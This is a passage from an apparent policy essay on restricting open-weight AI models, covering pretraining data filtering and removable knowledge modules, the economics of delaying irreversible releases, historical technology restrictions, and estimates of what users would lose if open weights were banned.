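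These models would be nearly useless to a hospital. The experiments used medicine only for convenience, but the choice of subject determines who loses. Developers of biological models already face this choice. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. A vaccine researcher may want a model trained on those viruses.

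Hacking is probably the hardest subject to remove. Much dangerous biology consists of findings in particular papers, whereas the skills for attacking a computer overlap with those for defending it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question, along with whether a model could acquire dangerous abilities from harmless text. A more capable model might also infer what the filter had removed.

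Users usually cannot inspect what a developer has left out of the training data, so they have to trust its choices. *Position* (2026) warns that data filtering can also serve censorship, though only organisations able to train a model from scratch can use it this way. A government that required developers to filter out virology could use the same process to remove political history.

Filtering still has a great advantage over the Clipper chip, which gave foreign customers good reason to avoid phones containing an American government key. A translator has no reason to avoid a model that knows little about viruses. Law-abiding people would therefore keep using filtered models even if unfiltered ones were available. Criminals would switch, so filtering prevents much harm only while unfiltered models are clearly worse.

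### Removable modules

Filtering produces one model for everyone, so vetted virologists lose the same capabilities as criminals. A developer could train a second model with the virology left in, but training two frontier models is extremely expensive. Researchers at the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, tried to get the same result from one training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules).

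For each sensitive subject, the researchers added a small group of extra units, called a module, to every layer of the model. The model learned from ordinary text in the usual way. When it trained on virology, it could use its general knowledge to make predictions, but the training changed mainly or only the virology module. Most of what the model learned about virology was therefore stored there, and deleting the module removed it.

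They tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and general performance stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. Deletion also resisted malicious fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. Since each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, a single training run produced 16 versions of the model. When the researchers left half of the training data unlabelled, GRAM isolated the sensitive subjects better than filtering did, which matters because nobody can label a large body of text perfectly.

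A developer of open weights could publish the model with the virology module deleted and keep the complete version on its own servers for vetted laboratories. The public file would have very little virology left to unlock, and specialists could still use the complete model, though they couldn't run it themselves. This is closer to the GPS arrangement than to Clipper, but it weakens the public version in only a few subjects instead of making all of it less accurate.

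The method described in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* is not yet ready for this use. The paper states that none of the company's production models use the method and that they might never use it. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters, and the researchers have not worked out how to train a modular model to follow instructions. They measured how well the models predicted text, which is a poor guide to whether someone could use one to plan an attack.

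As the models grew, deleting a module put them further behind an unmodified model of the same size. But the larger models were still better at the deleted subject than the smaller ones, because general ability makes up for some of the missing knowledge. The harm a model can do depends on its absolute ability, so a very large model without its virology module might still be more dangerous than a small one with it.

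Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Cybersecurity is the obvious candidate. Deleting the cybersecurity module had little effect on the model's general performance, but the experiments did not test the model on finding and repairing faults in a real program, which is what a company's security team would use it for.

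## Restricting a technology before its legitimate uses spread

Key escrow and data filtering both try to spare people who already use a technology. A government can also restrict a technology before many people use it. In 1950 a ban on strong encryption would have inconvenienced almost nobody outside the state, but by the late 1990s it would have disrupted banks, offices and online shops. Acting early therefore disrupts fewer existing users, but officials have to guess at both the harm they are preventing and the uses they are giving up.

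### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that governments can control a technology while it is new but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are apparent, he wrote, control is slow and costly (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes the later difficulty to groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. Such groups probably form faster around a general-purpose technology than a specialised one, because each new use can bring in another industry.

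Restricting a technology early takes value from its current users, who can describe what they would lose. It also prevents uses that nobody has invented yet, and nobody complains about losing those. Acting early keeps the first loss small but may make the second larger, so a restriction that meets little opposition can still sacrifice a lot of value. In the rule that compares the harm prevented (eH) with the value lost (cB), an early estimate of B is likely to be too low, and the restriction may keep it low by discouraging people from looking for new uses. H is also uncertain, because some misuses have not been invented yet either.

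According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge's remedies for the dilemma included keeping options open and preferring decisions that people can correct later. He also preferred systems made of many small units to ones that depend on a few very large ones. This advice gives reasons both for and against restricting model weights. Nobody can undo the publication of a dangerous model, which is a reason to hold it back. But an economy that ran on three or four closed models would also be hard to change, and open weights would give it alternatives.

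### What waiting is worth

Economists have worked out when it pays to delay a decision that nobody can reverse. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied the idea to natural resources. A landowner who leaves a forest standing this year can still clear it next year, but one who clears it now cannot change course if the forest turns out to be valuable. Waiting therefore has an option value, which is the expected gain from deciding later with better information. (Economists call this particular kind "quasi-option value".)

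Suppose a government can let a developer publish a new model's weights now, or wait a year and then decide. Publishing now would bring a benefit of 15 and no harm in the first year. After that, the benefit of publication would be 100 or 20, depending on how many uses people find, and the harm would be 10 or 120, depending on how much the model helps criminals. The four combinations are equally likely, and a year of testing would reveal which is true. The numbers are illustrative and the units arbitrary.

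| Later benefit | Later harm | Value of publishing now | Value of waiting, then choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 105 | 90 (publish) |
| 100 | 120 | −5 | 0 (withhold) |
| 20 | 10 | 25 | 10 (publish) |
| 20 | 120 | −85 | 0 (withhold) |
| Average | | 10 | 25 |

Publishing now is worth 10 on average and a permanent ban is worth nothing, so an official who compared only these two would publish. Waiting is worth 25. It gives up the first year's benefit but avoids both cases in which the harm exceeds the benefit. OECD's *Quasi-option value* subtracts the value of the better immediate choice from the value of waiting, which gives an option value of 15.

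Waiting is better here only because nobody can recall the weights. If the government could recall them, it would allow publication immediately, gain the first year's benefit and withdraw the model in the two bad cases, for an average of 40. A company that launches a closed model is in roughly this position.

Irreversible decisions can still be right. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's view that irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, and that people should weigh the reduced benefits against the costs as usual. If the worse harm in the example were 30 instead of 120, publishing now would be worth 55 and waiting would be worth 42.5.

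The option value is also easy to exaggerate. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. The same may well be true of model weights, because the estimates of their benefits and harms are so rough.

### When delay is the mistake

Waiting has no option value if nobody learns anything. If the year of testing in the example revealed nothing, the government would be just as uncertain afterwards and would expect a loss of 5 from publishing. It would withhold the model and gain nothing, so publishing at the start would have been better.

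Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between information that separate research can provide and information that only development can provide. Biologists can study a forest's plants without felling it, but an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether oil is there. When only development can provide the information, the case for doing some of it is stronger.

Economists disagree about which kind of learning matters more for AI. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that if regulators learn about harms from real use, society should generally adopt AI faster so that problems appear sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the risks over time and find that adoption should be gradual.

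Gans adds that the case for speed is stronger when adoption is reversible. That case is much weaker for open weights, because a developer cannot publish a model to a small group and be sure that it won't spread, whereas an oil company can drill a single well. If a dangerous model were published, regulators would learn a good deal about its harms, too late to do anything about that model but in time to help with the next one. They could learn much of this from hosted access and smaller open models, but they would learn less about what people do with weights on their own machines, where some of the least expected uses will be.

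Delay can also do permanent damage. The OECD gives the example of global warming, where waiting for better science might avoid unnecessary spending but lets irreversible warming continue. For open weights, the permanent loss might be investment. Suppose the larger benefit in the example depended on companies starting to build tools around the model this year, and that they would otherwise commit to other projects. The later benefit would then be 20 at most, so the value of waiting would fall to 5 and publishing now would be better.

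*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. In the model, a company decides how fast to expand a technology that nobody can scale back. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm. The paper proves that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. Such a limit caps how far the technology may expand in each period, based on what the regulator has learned so far. It can also allow time to develop defences. It would suit a hosted AI model, because the company could admit more customers every month. Publishing the weights is much harder to slow down, because the file becomes available to everyone at once.

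### The atomic monopoly

The United States restricted nuclear technology very early. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress admitted that the effects of civilian use "cannot now be determined", but it made a new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can fuel bombs or reactors. The Commission also owned every plant that produced this material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Data about weapons and nuclear power became secret.

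Congress left room for other uses. The Commission could distribute radioactive by-products for research, medicine and industry, and it could give researchers fissionable material in quantities too small for a bomb. If another civilian use became practical, the Commission had to report it to the President, who would pass the report to Congress. The Commission could license that use only after Congress had been in session for another ninety days.

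The monopoly lasted eight years. By the early 1950s, critics complained that it left too little to private enterprise, overemphasised military work and kept too much secret from other countries, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors and use fissionable material, although the Commission kept legal title to the material for another decade. The DOE Office of Environmental Management's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993) also connects the change to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

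The country's first full-scale nuclear power station did not open until 1957. Congress therefore acted on uses it expected, before nuclear electricity had any customers. There was pressure to open the technology even though civilian uses had been kept few, because companies and politicians could already imagine what it might do.

Secrecy about nuclear weapons lasted much longer. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) explains that data about these weapons are "born classified", meaning they are secret even if a private scientist produces them without government funding. The secrecy was not perfect. A court once stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, even though its author had used public sources. The court lifted the order after a newspaper printed similar information.

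### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that a modified microbe might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including ones that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The pause was voluntary, but researchers generally observed it.

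In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. The US government issued rules for the research it funded in 1976, then relaxed them as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria, and vaccines followed.

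The pause is a good example of waiting to keep options open. It lasted about seven months, at a time when only a few laboratories could do the experiments and no company had a product to sell. Scientists used the time to agree on precautions, then learned about the risks through contained experiments. The pause may have delayed some medicines, but probably not by much. A similar pause would be harder to arrange for AI models because their developers are commercial rivals in several countries.

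### Academic cryptography

The US government was less successful at restricting academic research on cryptography. According to the National Research Council, an NSA employee warned an engineering society in the late 1970s that a talk by Stanford researchers, including Martin Hellman, might break export law. The researchers gave the talk anyway after consulting the university's lawyers. The NSA also imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin, but it was later lifted.

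Next, the NSA tried to control research funding. In 1980 the cryptographer Leonard Adleman applied for a grant from the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency. The NSA offered to take over the funding of all unclassified work in cryptography, which would have let it review every proposal for secrets. The White House decided that both agencies should continue to fund the research. This left the NSA with a voluntary review of papers, which began the same year and led it to request only a few changes. The National Research Council found no apparent long-term effect on academic research.

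### Whether acting early made the difference

| Restriction | Legitimate uses when it began | Uses that came later | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of nuclear weapon designs, 1946 | Almost none outside the state | Still very few | Largely |
| State monopoly on nuclear energy, 1946 | Research and medicine | Electricity | Eight years, with state title to fuel for ten more |
| Pause on some DNA experiments, 1974 | Research | Insulin, vaccines | About seven months, then looser rules |
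| Limits on academic cryptography, late 1970s | Banks and some other companies | Online commerce and much else | Only as voluntary review |

The two nuclear restrictions are the fairest to compare because Congress imposed them in the same Act. Most of the secrecy around weapon designs, which still have few legitimate uses, has survived. But the monopoly on nuclear energy ended within a decade, because the technology had promising civilian uses. Timing cannot explain the difference, since both restrictions began equally early. The number of legitimate uses explains it fairly well, although danger also matters, since governments would guard a bomb design closely even if it had a few more civilian uses.

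However, restrictions did not always last even when a technology had few uses. Cryptography had few civilian users in the 1970s, but the NSA still failed to control the research. Mathematicians need little equipment and no scarce material, so the agency had no equivalent of the Commission's uranium. Acting early seems to help most when the state already holds something that other people need and few of them have a legitimate reason to want it.

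Four American cases can't establish this firmly. The sample is also biased toward restrictions that governments later relaxed, because historians can see which uses followed. If an early restriction had permanently prevented a valuable technology, nobody would know what its uses would have been.

### The interval before release

It is too late to restrict today's open-weight models before their legitimate uses spread. Hedlin lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable ones available in September 2026. Early restriction can therefore apply only to capabilities that no published model has yet.

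Even a ban on publishing a new model would not be as early as the Act of 1946, because a new model takes over most of its predecessor's uses. A startup that reads builders' invoices with last year's model will want this year's, so the ban would have opponents from the first day. A limit on one new capability, such as expert help with making pathogens, would be closer to an early restriction. Few legitimate users would depend on that capability yet, and developers could still publish the rest of the model if they managed to remove the capability.

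Some American proposals would act before a model's legitimate uses spread. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted requirements based on capability, including evaluations that a model must pass before deployment. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would let the government stop a release.

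The main argument for acting before release is that a government can publish withheld weights later but can't withdraw published ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes every precaution before release more important. The interval also gives defenders time to prepare. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats this as a race in which selected defenders receive a model first and try to put protection in place before attackers get an equivalent. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers succeed at a rate of λ, and the weights become public after τ years, the chance that a defender wins is

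μ/(μ + λ) × [1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)].

In Commey's illustrative baseline, defenders need about five months on average and attackers a little over a year. A one-year head start would then work about 70 per cent of the time. If defenders needed two years and attackers three months, it would work only 11 per cent of the time, and extending it would hardly help. A long delay therefore does little by itself if hospitals and small companies are slow to install the protection.

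Commey also compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31 per cent, permanent control in 18 per cent and publication with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These shares depend heavily on the ranges of values Commey chose, and they are not probabilities. Permanent control was best in 31.5 per cent of combinations when the benefits of openness were in the lowest quarter of their range, but in only 6.5 per cent when they were in the highest quarter. If breadth of use raises those benefits, it weakens the case for permanent control even before the uses have appeared.

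Critics think such limits are premature, as an open letter argued in July 2026. They can point out that nobody has yet seen the harm the limits would prevent. Evaluators might identify that harm in advance, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cautions that holding a model back requires more confidence in evaluations than present methods can justify. Weak evaluations also make it hard to show that a model is safe, so they do not clearly favour either side. They do make a long delay less attractive, because a government that cannot measure the danger may learn little by waiting.

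Another objection is that restrictions gain supporters once they are in place. Companies that sell closed models would benefit from limits on open competitors, and agencies that issue licences seldom ask to give up that power. A temporary limit could therefore become as hard to remove as the technology would have been to control once its uses had spread.

A rule could address this by stating in advance what evidence would end it. Congress tried something similar in 1946 when it required the Atomic Energy Commission to report on practical civilian uses, but it let the Commission, which held the monopoly, judge when a use was practical. An expiry date would be stricter, since the limit would lapse unless the regulator showed what it had learned and why the danger remained. It would also be riskier, because a developer could publish the weights the day after a missed deadline, and nobody could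 recall them.

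## The value lost when open weights are restricted

While a restriction is in force, users lose the benefit they would have had from open weights, minus what they get from the best substitute left to them. This is the value lost (cB) that the rule compares with the harm prevented (eH). It is usually much smaller than the total value of what people do with open weights, because most of them would switch to a substitute. If an open-weight model is worth $100 a month to a translator and a closed one is worth $90, each after subtracting its price, a ban on open weights costs the translator $10 a month.

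The best substitute depends on the restriction. If a government banned companies from hosting Chinese models, a startup could switch to an American open-weight model. If it banned the publication of all new weights, the startup would probably have to use a closed model, and a hospital with confidential records might have no good substitute.

### What users can lose

The most obvious loss is that users pay more. The closed model they can afford may also do the job less well. The loss of private fine-tuning, use on one's own machines and research on the weights is harder to measure in money.

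People who have never used an open-weight model can lose too, because sellers of closed models may charge more once a cheap competitor is gone. A restriction also changes the incentive to build new models, which could be a benefit, since companies that no longer compete with free models might invest more. Economists have measured the direct effect on prices fairly carefully but have hardly measured the other effects.

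### Prices on OpenRouter

The best evidence on prices comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models from competing companies. For *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Nagle and Yue collected OpenRouter's daily prices and usage from May to September 2025, when it handled just under 1 per cent of the market. Companies in this market charge by the token.

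Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens in the summer of 2025, weighted by use, while open models cost $0.23, about an eighth as much. Closed models cost about six times as much by a slightly different average in the same paper. Open models are cheap mainly because anyone with the hardware can host them. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter and competed on price, while GPT-5 was available only from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft.

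Open and closed models differed much less in quality than in price. Open models scored about 90 per cent as well as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science. In the first half of 2025, an open model took 13 weeks on average to match the best closed model on that test, down from 27 weeks a year earlier. Closed models still accounted for about 80 per cent of the tokens processed on OpenRouter and about 96 per cent of the revenue.

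### Savings from switching and the cost of a ban

Nagle and Yue estimated how much users were overpaying for closed models. For each week from June to August 2025, they took every closed model in use and looked for an open one that was cheaper and scored higher on a benchmark. For example, Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 at science and programming and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1. If several open models qualified, they tried choosing the best performer, the cheapest, or the one with the best ratio of performance to price. If none qualified, they assumed users kept the closed model. They repeated the analysis with four benchmarks.

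Switching would have cut total spending on OpenRouter by between 57 and 80 per cent, with a median of 70.6 per cent. The whole market was worth an estimated $35.1 billion in 2025, based on a survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, so the median cut would save $24.8 billion a year. Other estimates of the market's size and of the saving give totals between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

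The $24.8 billion is what users of closed models could have saved by adopting open ones. It should not be treated as the cost of banning open weights, because nobody is making that saving now, so a ban cannot take it away.

Nagle and Yue also ran the calculation in reverse, which gives a much closer estimate of what a ban would cost. They supposed that open models had vanished and that each user had moved to the cheapest closed model that performed at least as well. Total spending would have risen by 1.0 to 3.5 per cent, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year across the market. The increase is small partly because open models had a small share of use, and partly because companies such as Google sold cheap closed models that could do the same work.

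The larger figure is still somewhat relevant to a permanent ban, which would prevent people from making those savings later. How much they would have saved depends on why they had not already switched to open models. In Eastwood's article for MIT's business school, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, Nagle separates good reasons from mistaken ones. A company that has built its software around a closed model would have to pay to rebuild it, an expense the estimate omits. Other companies wrongly believe that using an open model makes their private data public, and they may well change their minds. Even under a ban, users of expensive closed models could save some of the $24.8 billion by switching to newer, cheaper closed ones.

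### An example with ten billion tokens

Suppose the startup that reads builders' invoices processes 10 billion tokens a month. At average 2025 prices, it would pay $2,300 for an open model and $18,600 for a closed one. A ban on open weights would seem to cost it $16,300 a month.

This greatly overstates the loss. The average price of closed models includes models that customers bought for very difficult work, such as OpenAI's o1-pro, which cost $150 per million tokens. The startup doesn't need such a model to read an invoice, so it would look for a cheap closed model that could do the job.

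The totals in Nagle and Yue allow a rough correction. Open models earned about 4 per cent of revenue on OpenRouter, which would be about $1.5 billion if that share held across a $35.1 billion market. Without open models, their users would have paid $350 million to $1.23 billion more, an increase of roughly 24 to 84 per cent. If the startup were typical, its monthly bill would rise from $2,300 to between $2,850 and $4,200. That increase would be at most about an eighth of what the average prices suggest.

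Comparisons in the press often have the same fault. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares DeepSeek V4 Flash's price of $0.14 per million input tokens with GPT-5.5's price of $5.00. But GPT-5.5 is a flagship model, and someone content with V4 Flash would be unlikely to replace it with a flagship.

Prices per token can also mislead because some models use more tokens than others for the same job. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, gives the example of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Its tokens cost roughly half as much as those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it produced about 130 million of them on a standard set of tests, compared with about 63 million for the median model. Running the tests on Kimi K3 therefore cost only 29 per cent less than running them on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kimi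 K3 worked at about half the speed.

### The shift of 2026

OpenRouter changed a great deal in the year after the first study. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, estimated how much of its traffic in three separate weeks went to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four companies (trillion tokens) | Their share |
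|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

In six months the four companies' share fell from 62 to 23 per cent, although their traffic nearly tripled. Taboga warns that the 23 per cent is not directly comparable with the 80 per cent that closed models had in 2025, so the two figures do not show that open models went from a fifth of the traffic to more than three-quarters. The earlier study divided all models into open and closed and averaged several months. Taboga's figures cover four companies in single weeks, so the other 77 per cent includes other companies' closed models. The July week also began only four days after the release of Kimi K3.

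Still, Taboga used the same definition for all three weeks, so the four companies did lose a large share, much of it probably to open models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight. It added that most corporate work, such as summarising documents and answering customers, does not need the most capable model.

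Ordinary businesses have moved to open models more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, who chose a service that makes switching easy. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) presents a September 2026 survey of about 400 decision-makers at American businesses. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese account of the results, reports that open models' share of tokens rose from 11 to 19 per cent in a year, while their share of spending on models fell from 6 to 4 per cent. Both could happen because the average price of open models had fallen to $0.13 per million tokens, against $0.70 for closed models. The startup's 10 billion tokens would cost $1,300 with open models or $7,000 with closed ones.

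The estimate of $350 million to $1.23 billion is therefore probably too low for 2026. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), another Chinese account of the survey, reports that the use of open models grew 22.5-fold in a year, to about 2,900 trillion tokens a month. At $0.13 per million, those tokens cost about $4.5 billion a year. If a ban raised the bills by 24 to 84 per cent, as the figures for 2025 imply, the users would pay an extra $1.1 billion to $3.8 billion a year. This update is rough because it assumes that cheap closed models are as good a substitute as they were in 2025.

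The update also shows how the two estimates from 2025 are connected. When a company switches from an expensive closed model to a cheap open one, a potential saving becomes an actual one. A ban could then take that saving away, so the cost of a ban grows as more companies switch.

### Who uses open models, and who is counting

In the Menlo Ventures survey, 89 per cent of American businesses' spending on open models went to Chinese ones. Moonshot AI's Kimi models received 61 per cent, DeepSeek 15 per cent and Z.ai's GLM 11 per cent, while Meta's Llama, the leading American family, received 7 per cent. A ban limited to hosting Chinese models would therefore affect most of this spending. American open-weight models would remain as substitutes, but these businesses spent little on them when they could choose either.

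The number of businesses involved is still modest. Fortune (2026) cites data from Ramp, which tracks its customers' spending. In July 2026, 6.1 per cent of the businesses that paid for AI were paying a platform that hosts open models, up from 4.5 per cent in January. These figures miss companies that run a downloaded model on their own computers, because they make no platform payments for Ramp to record.

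A far higher figure is often quoted: 80 per cent of American startups use Chinese models. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, traces it to a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and calls it a rough estimate. Luong describes these startups as building their own variants of Chinese models. That is hard to reconcile with the Menlo Ventures survey, in which only 10 per cent of AI developers did any post-training, which includes fine-tuning.

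Andreessen Horowitz's own survey of 100 large companies also differs from the partner's estimate. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) describe a market that an "emerging oligopoly" continues to dominate. Startups may well behave differently, so the survey does not refute the estimate, but one investor's rough guess is a poor basis for calculating the value lost to a ban.

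Several of the people who produce these numbers have a stake in them. Nagle is chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Menlo Ventures commissioned its survey from the polling company Morning Consult. It has invested in Anthropic, which sells closed models, and in OpenRouter, which takes a fee on traffic to both open and closed models. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenRouter. The finding that open models receive only 4 per cent of spending favours Anthropic, but the growth in open models' share of tokens does not, so the survey does not look like simple advertising. Even the academic estimate of $24.8 billion depends on Menlo's figure for the size of the market.

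### Losses that prices miss

The OpenRouter calculations leave out fine-tuned models and models that people run on their own machines. Nobody has yet estimated the value of open models as a basis for fine-tuning and as a source of knowledge for other developers, but Nagle and Yue acknowledge that it could exceed everything they measured.

This value appears to be substantial. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) cites Hugging Face's count of more than 150,000 published variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Many of these may have hardly any users, so the count is better evidence that variants are easy to make than that they are valuable. Luong gives a more telling example. In late 2025 the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a small video-captioning model that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had made by fine-tuning a Qwen model.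 A developer can adapt an existing model like this in days, whereas building one from scratch takes months.

Fine-tuning a hosted closed model would be an adequate substitute for open weights for some customers. In the Menlo Ventures survey, 91 per cent of the developers who did post-training already relied on an outside partner. These developers would probably lose less than a hospital would if open weights were restricted. Taboga describes the organisations able to turn published weights into a working service as an important but small part of the market.

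A small group can nevertheless account for most of the loss. Suppose, purely for illustration, that all users get the same benefit from open weights. Nine-tenths of them have a good substitute and would lose 5 per cent of that benefit under a ban, while the remaining tenth have a bad one and would lose 80 per cent. The share of legitimate value destroyed (c) is then

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.125.

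The small group bears 0.08 of this loss, or nearly two-thirds of the total. The more purposes a model serves, the more likely it is that some of them have no good substitute, which average prices don't show. A government could reduce the loss considerably by exempting the small group, if it could identify these users and trust them not to pass the weights on.

Higher prices for closed models could matter even more. The estimate of $350 million to $1.23 billion assumes that closed companies would not raise their prices once open models were gone. Nagle and Yue think it likely that cheap open models hold those prices down, though they cannot prove it. Closed models accounted for about $33.7 billion of the $35.1 billion market in their analysis, so a 5 per cent price rise would cost customers about $1.7 billion a year, more than the entire direct loss.

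Most of that money would go from customers to AI companies, so it would not be a loss to society as a whole. For an American government weighing costs and benefits, American companies' higher profits would offset much of the increase in American customers' bills. A country that imports nearly all its AI would have no such profits to offset its customers' higher bills.

### Replacement costs and surveys

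Economists can also value something that has no price by estimating what it would cost to replace. In 2024 Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou did this for open-source software, estimating what its users would have to pay for proprietary substitutes. The same method can be used to estimate what users of open models would have to pay for substitutes if the weights were restricted.

The replacement cost of model weights can vary greatly depending on who replaces them. Taboga cites an estimate of $170 million for the computing power Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. If one company trained an equivalent and shared it, the replacement cost would be about $170 million. If a thousand users each trained their own, it would be $170 billion. In practice hardly any of them would do so, since they could buy access to a closed model for far less. The price of that access is therefore the better measure,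 at least for users who only need answers from a model.

Researchers can also survey people about what a service is worth to them, for instance by asking how much money they would want to give it up. The amount by which this value exceeds what people pay is their consumer surplus. Nagle and Yue report that Collis and Brynjolfsson used a survey in 2025 to estimate a consumer surplus of $97 billion from chatbots such as ChatGPT. This estimate doesn't measure the value lost when open weights are restricted, because people who lost access to them would still have ChatGPT.

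| Estimate | What it compares | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue, savings from switching | Closed models with better and cheaper open ones | $24.8 billion a year |
| Nagle and Yue, open models removed | Open models with the cheapest adequate closed ones | $350 million to $1.23 billion a year |
| Collis and Brynjolfsson | Having chatbots with not having them | $97 billion |
| Replacing Llama 3.1 once | An existing model with a newly trained equivalent | About $170 million in computing |

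A survey could measure the lost value fairly directly by asking hospitals, startups and laboratories how much they would have to be paid to give up open weights while keeping access to every closed model. Their answers would cover privacy, control and fine-tuning, which the OpenRouter data miss. But respondents who expected a ban would have a reason to exaggerate, as the software industry had when it estimated its losses from controls on cryptography.

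### Would restrictions encourage investment?

Open weights might also discourage companies from building frontier models, because a company that expects a nearly free competitor within months may decide that training one is not worth the money. If so, restricting open weights would lead to better closed models, which would offset some of the loss to users.

Open weights give investors in American AI developers some reason for concern. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* describes developers who spend enormous sums on each new model and then see competitors, some of which give their models away, catch up almost at once. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60 per cent of venture capital committed to American startups. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) reports that the technology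 industry's new enthusiasm for open weights has made the return on that money less certain.

The objection is stronger if open developers depend on closed ones. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi asks who will pay for the hardware and energy that training requires. He points out that if developers of open models rely on distillation from closed ones, they largely depend on training that the closed companies paid for. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract about 16 million exchanges from its Claude models. The accusation remains contested. Even if it is true, a government could act against the fraudulent accounts without restricting the weights of developers who didn't use such accounts.

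So far, competition from open models has not visibly reduced investment. Taboga notes that the quarterly revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Anthropic released a stronger model within days of Kimi K3's release. According to the Menlo Ventures report, annual business spending on AI more than quadrupled to $177 billion, and the share going to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 50 to 69 per cent.

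Taboga explains this by arguing that open weights redistribute profits within the industry without eliminating them. Customers mostly buy a complete service that includes a model, software, servers and guarantees, and publishing the weights gives away only the model. In the 1990s, free open-source web servers similarly helped make the commercial internet possible, which increased demand for databases and other products that companies could sell.

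This reply is good evidence that investment has not collapsed, but it does not rule out that investment would have been even higher without open models. Demand for AI was growing so fast that almost any supplier could have expanded.

The companies most at risk may be other developers of open models. In the three days around the release of Kimi K3, shares in its Chinese competitors Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell by 35 and 17 per cent, while the Nasdaq 100 index of mostly technology companies fell by 3 per cent. Taboga cautions that earnings reports and news of a war also affected share prices that week. Venture capitalists have shown little interest in American startups trying to build open models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startups Try to Counter Chinese Models as VC Interest Wanes* (2026).

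### Why companies give weights away

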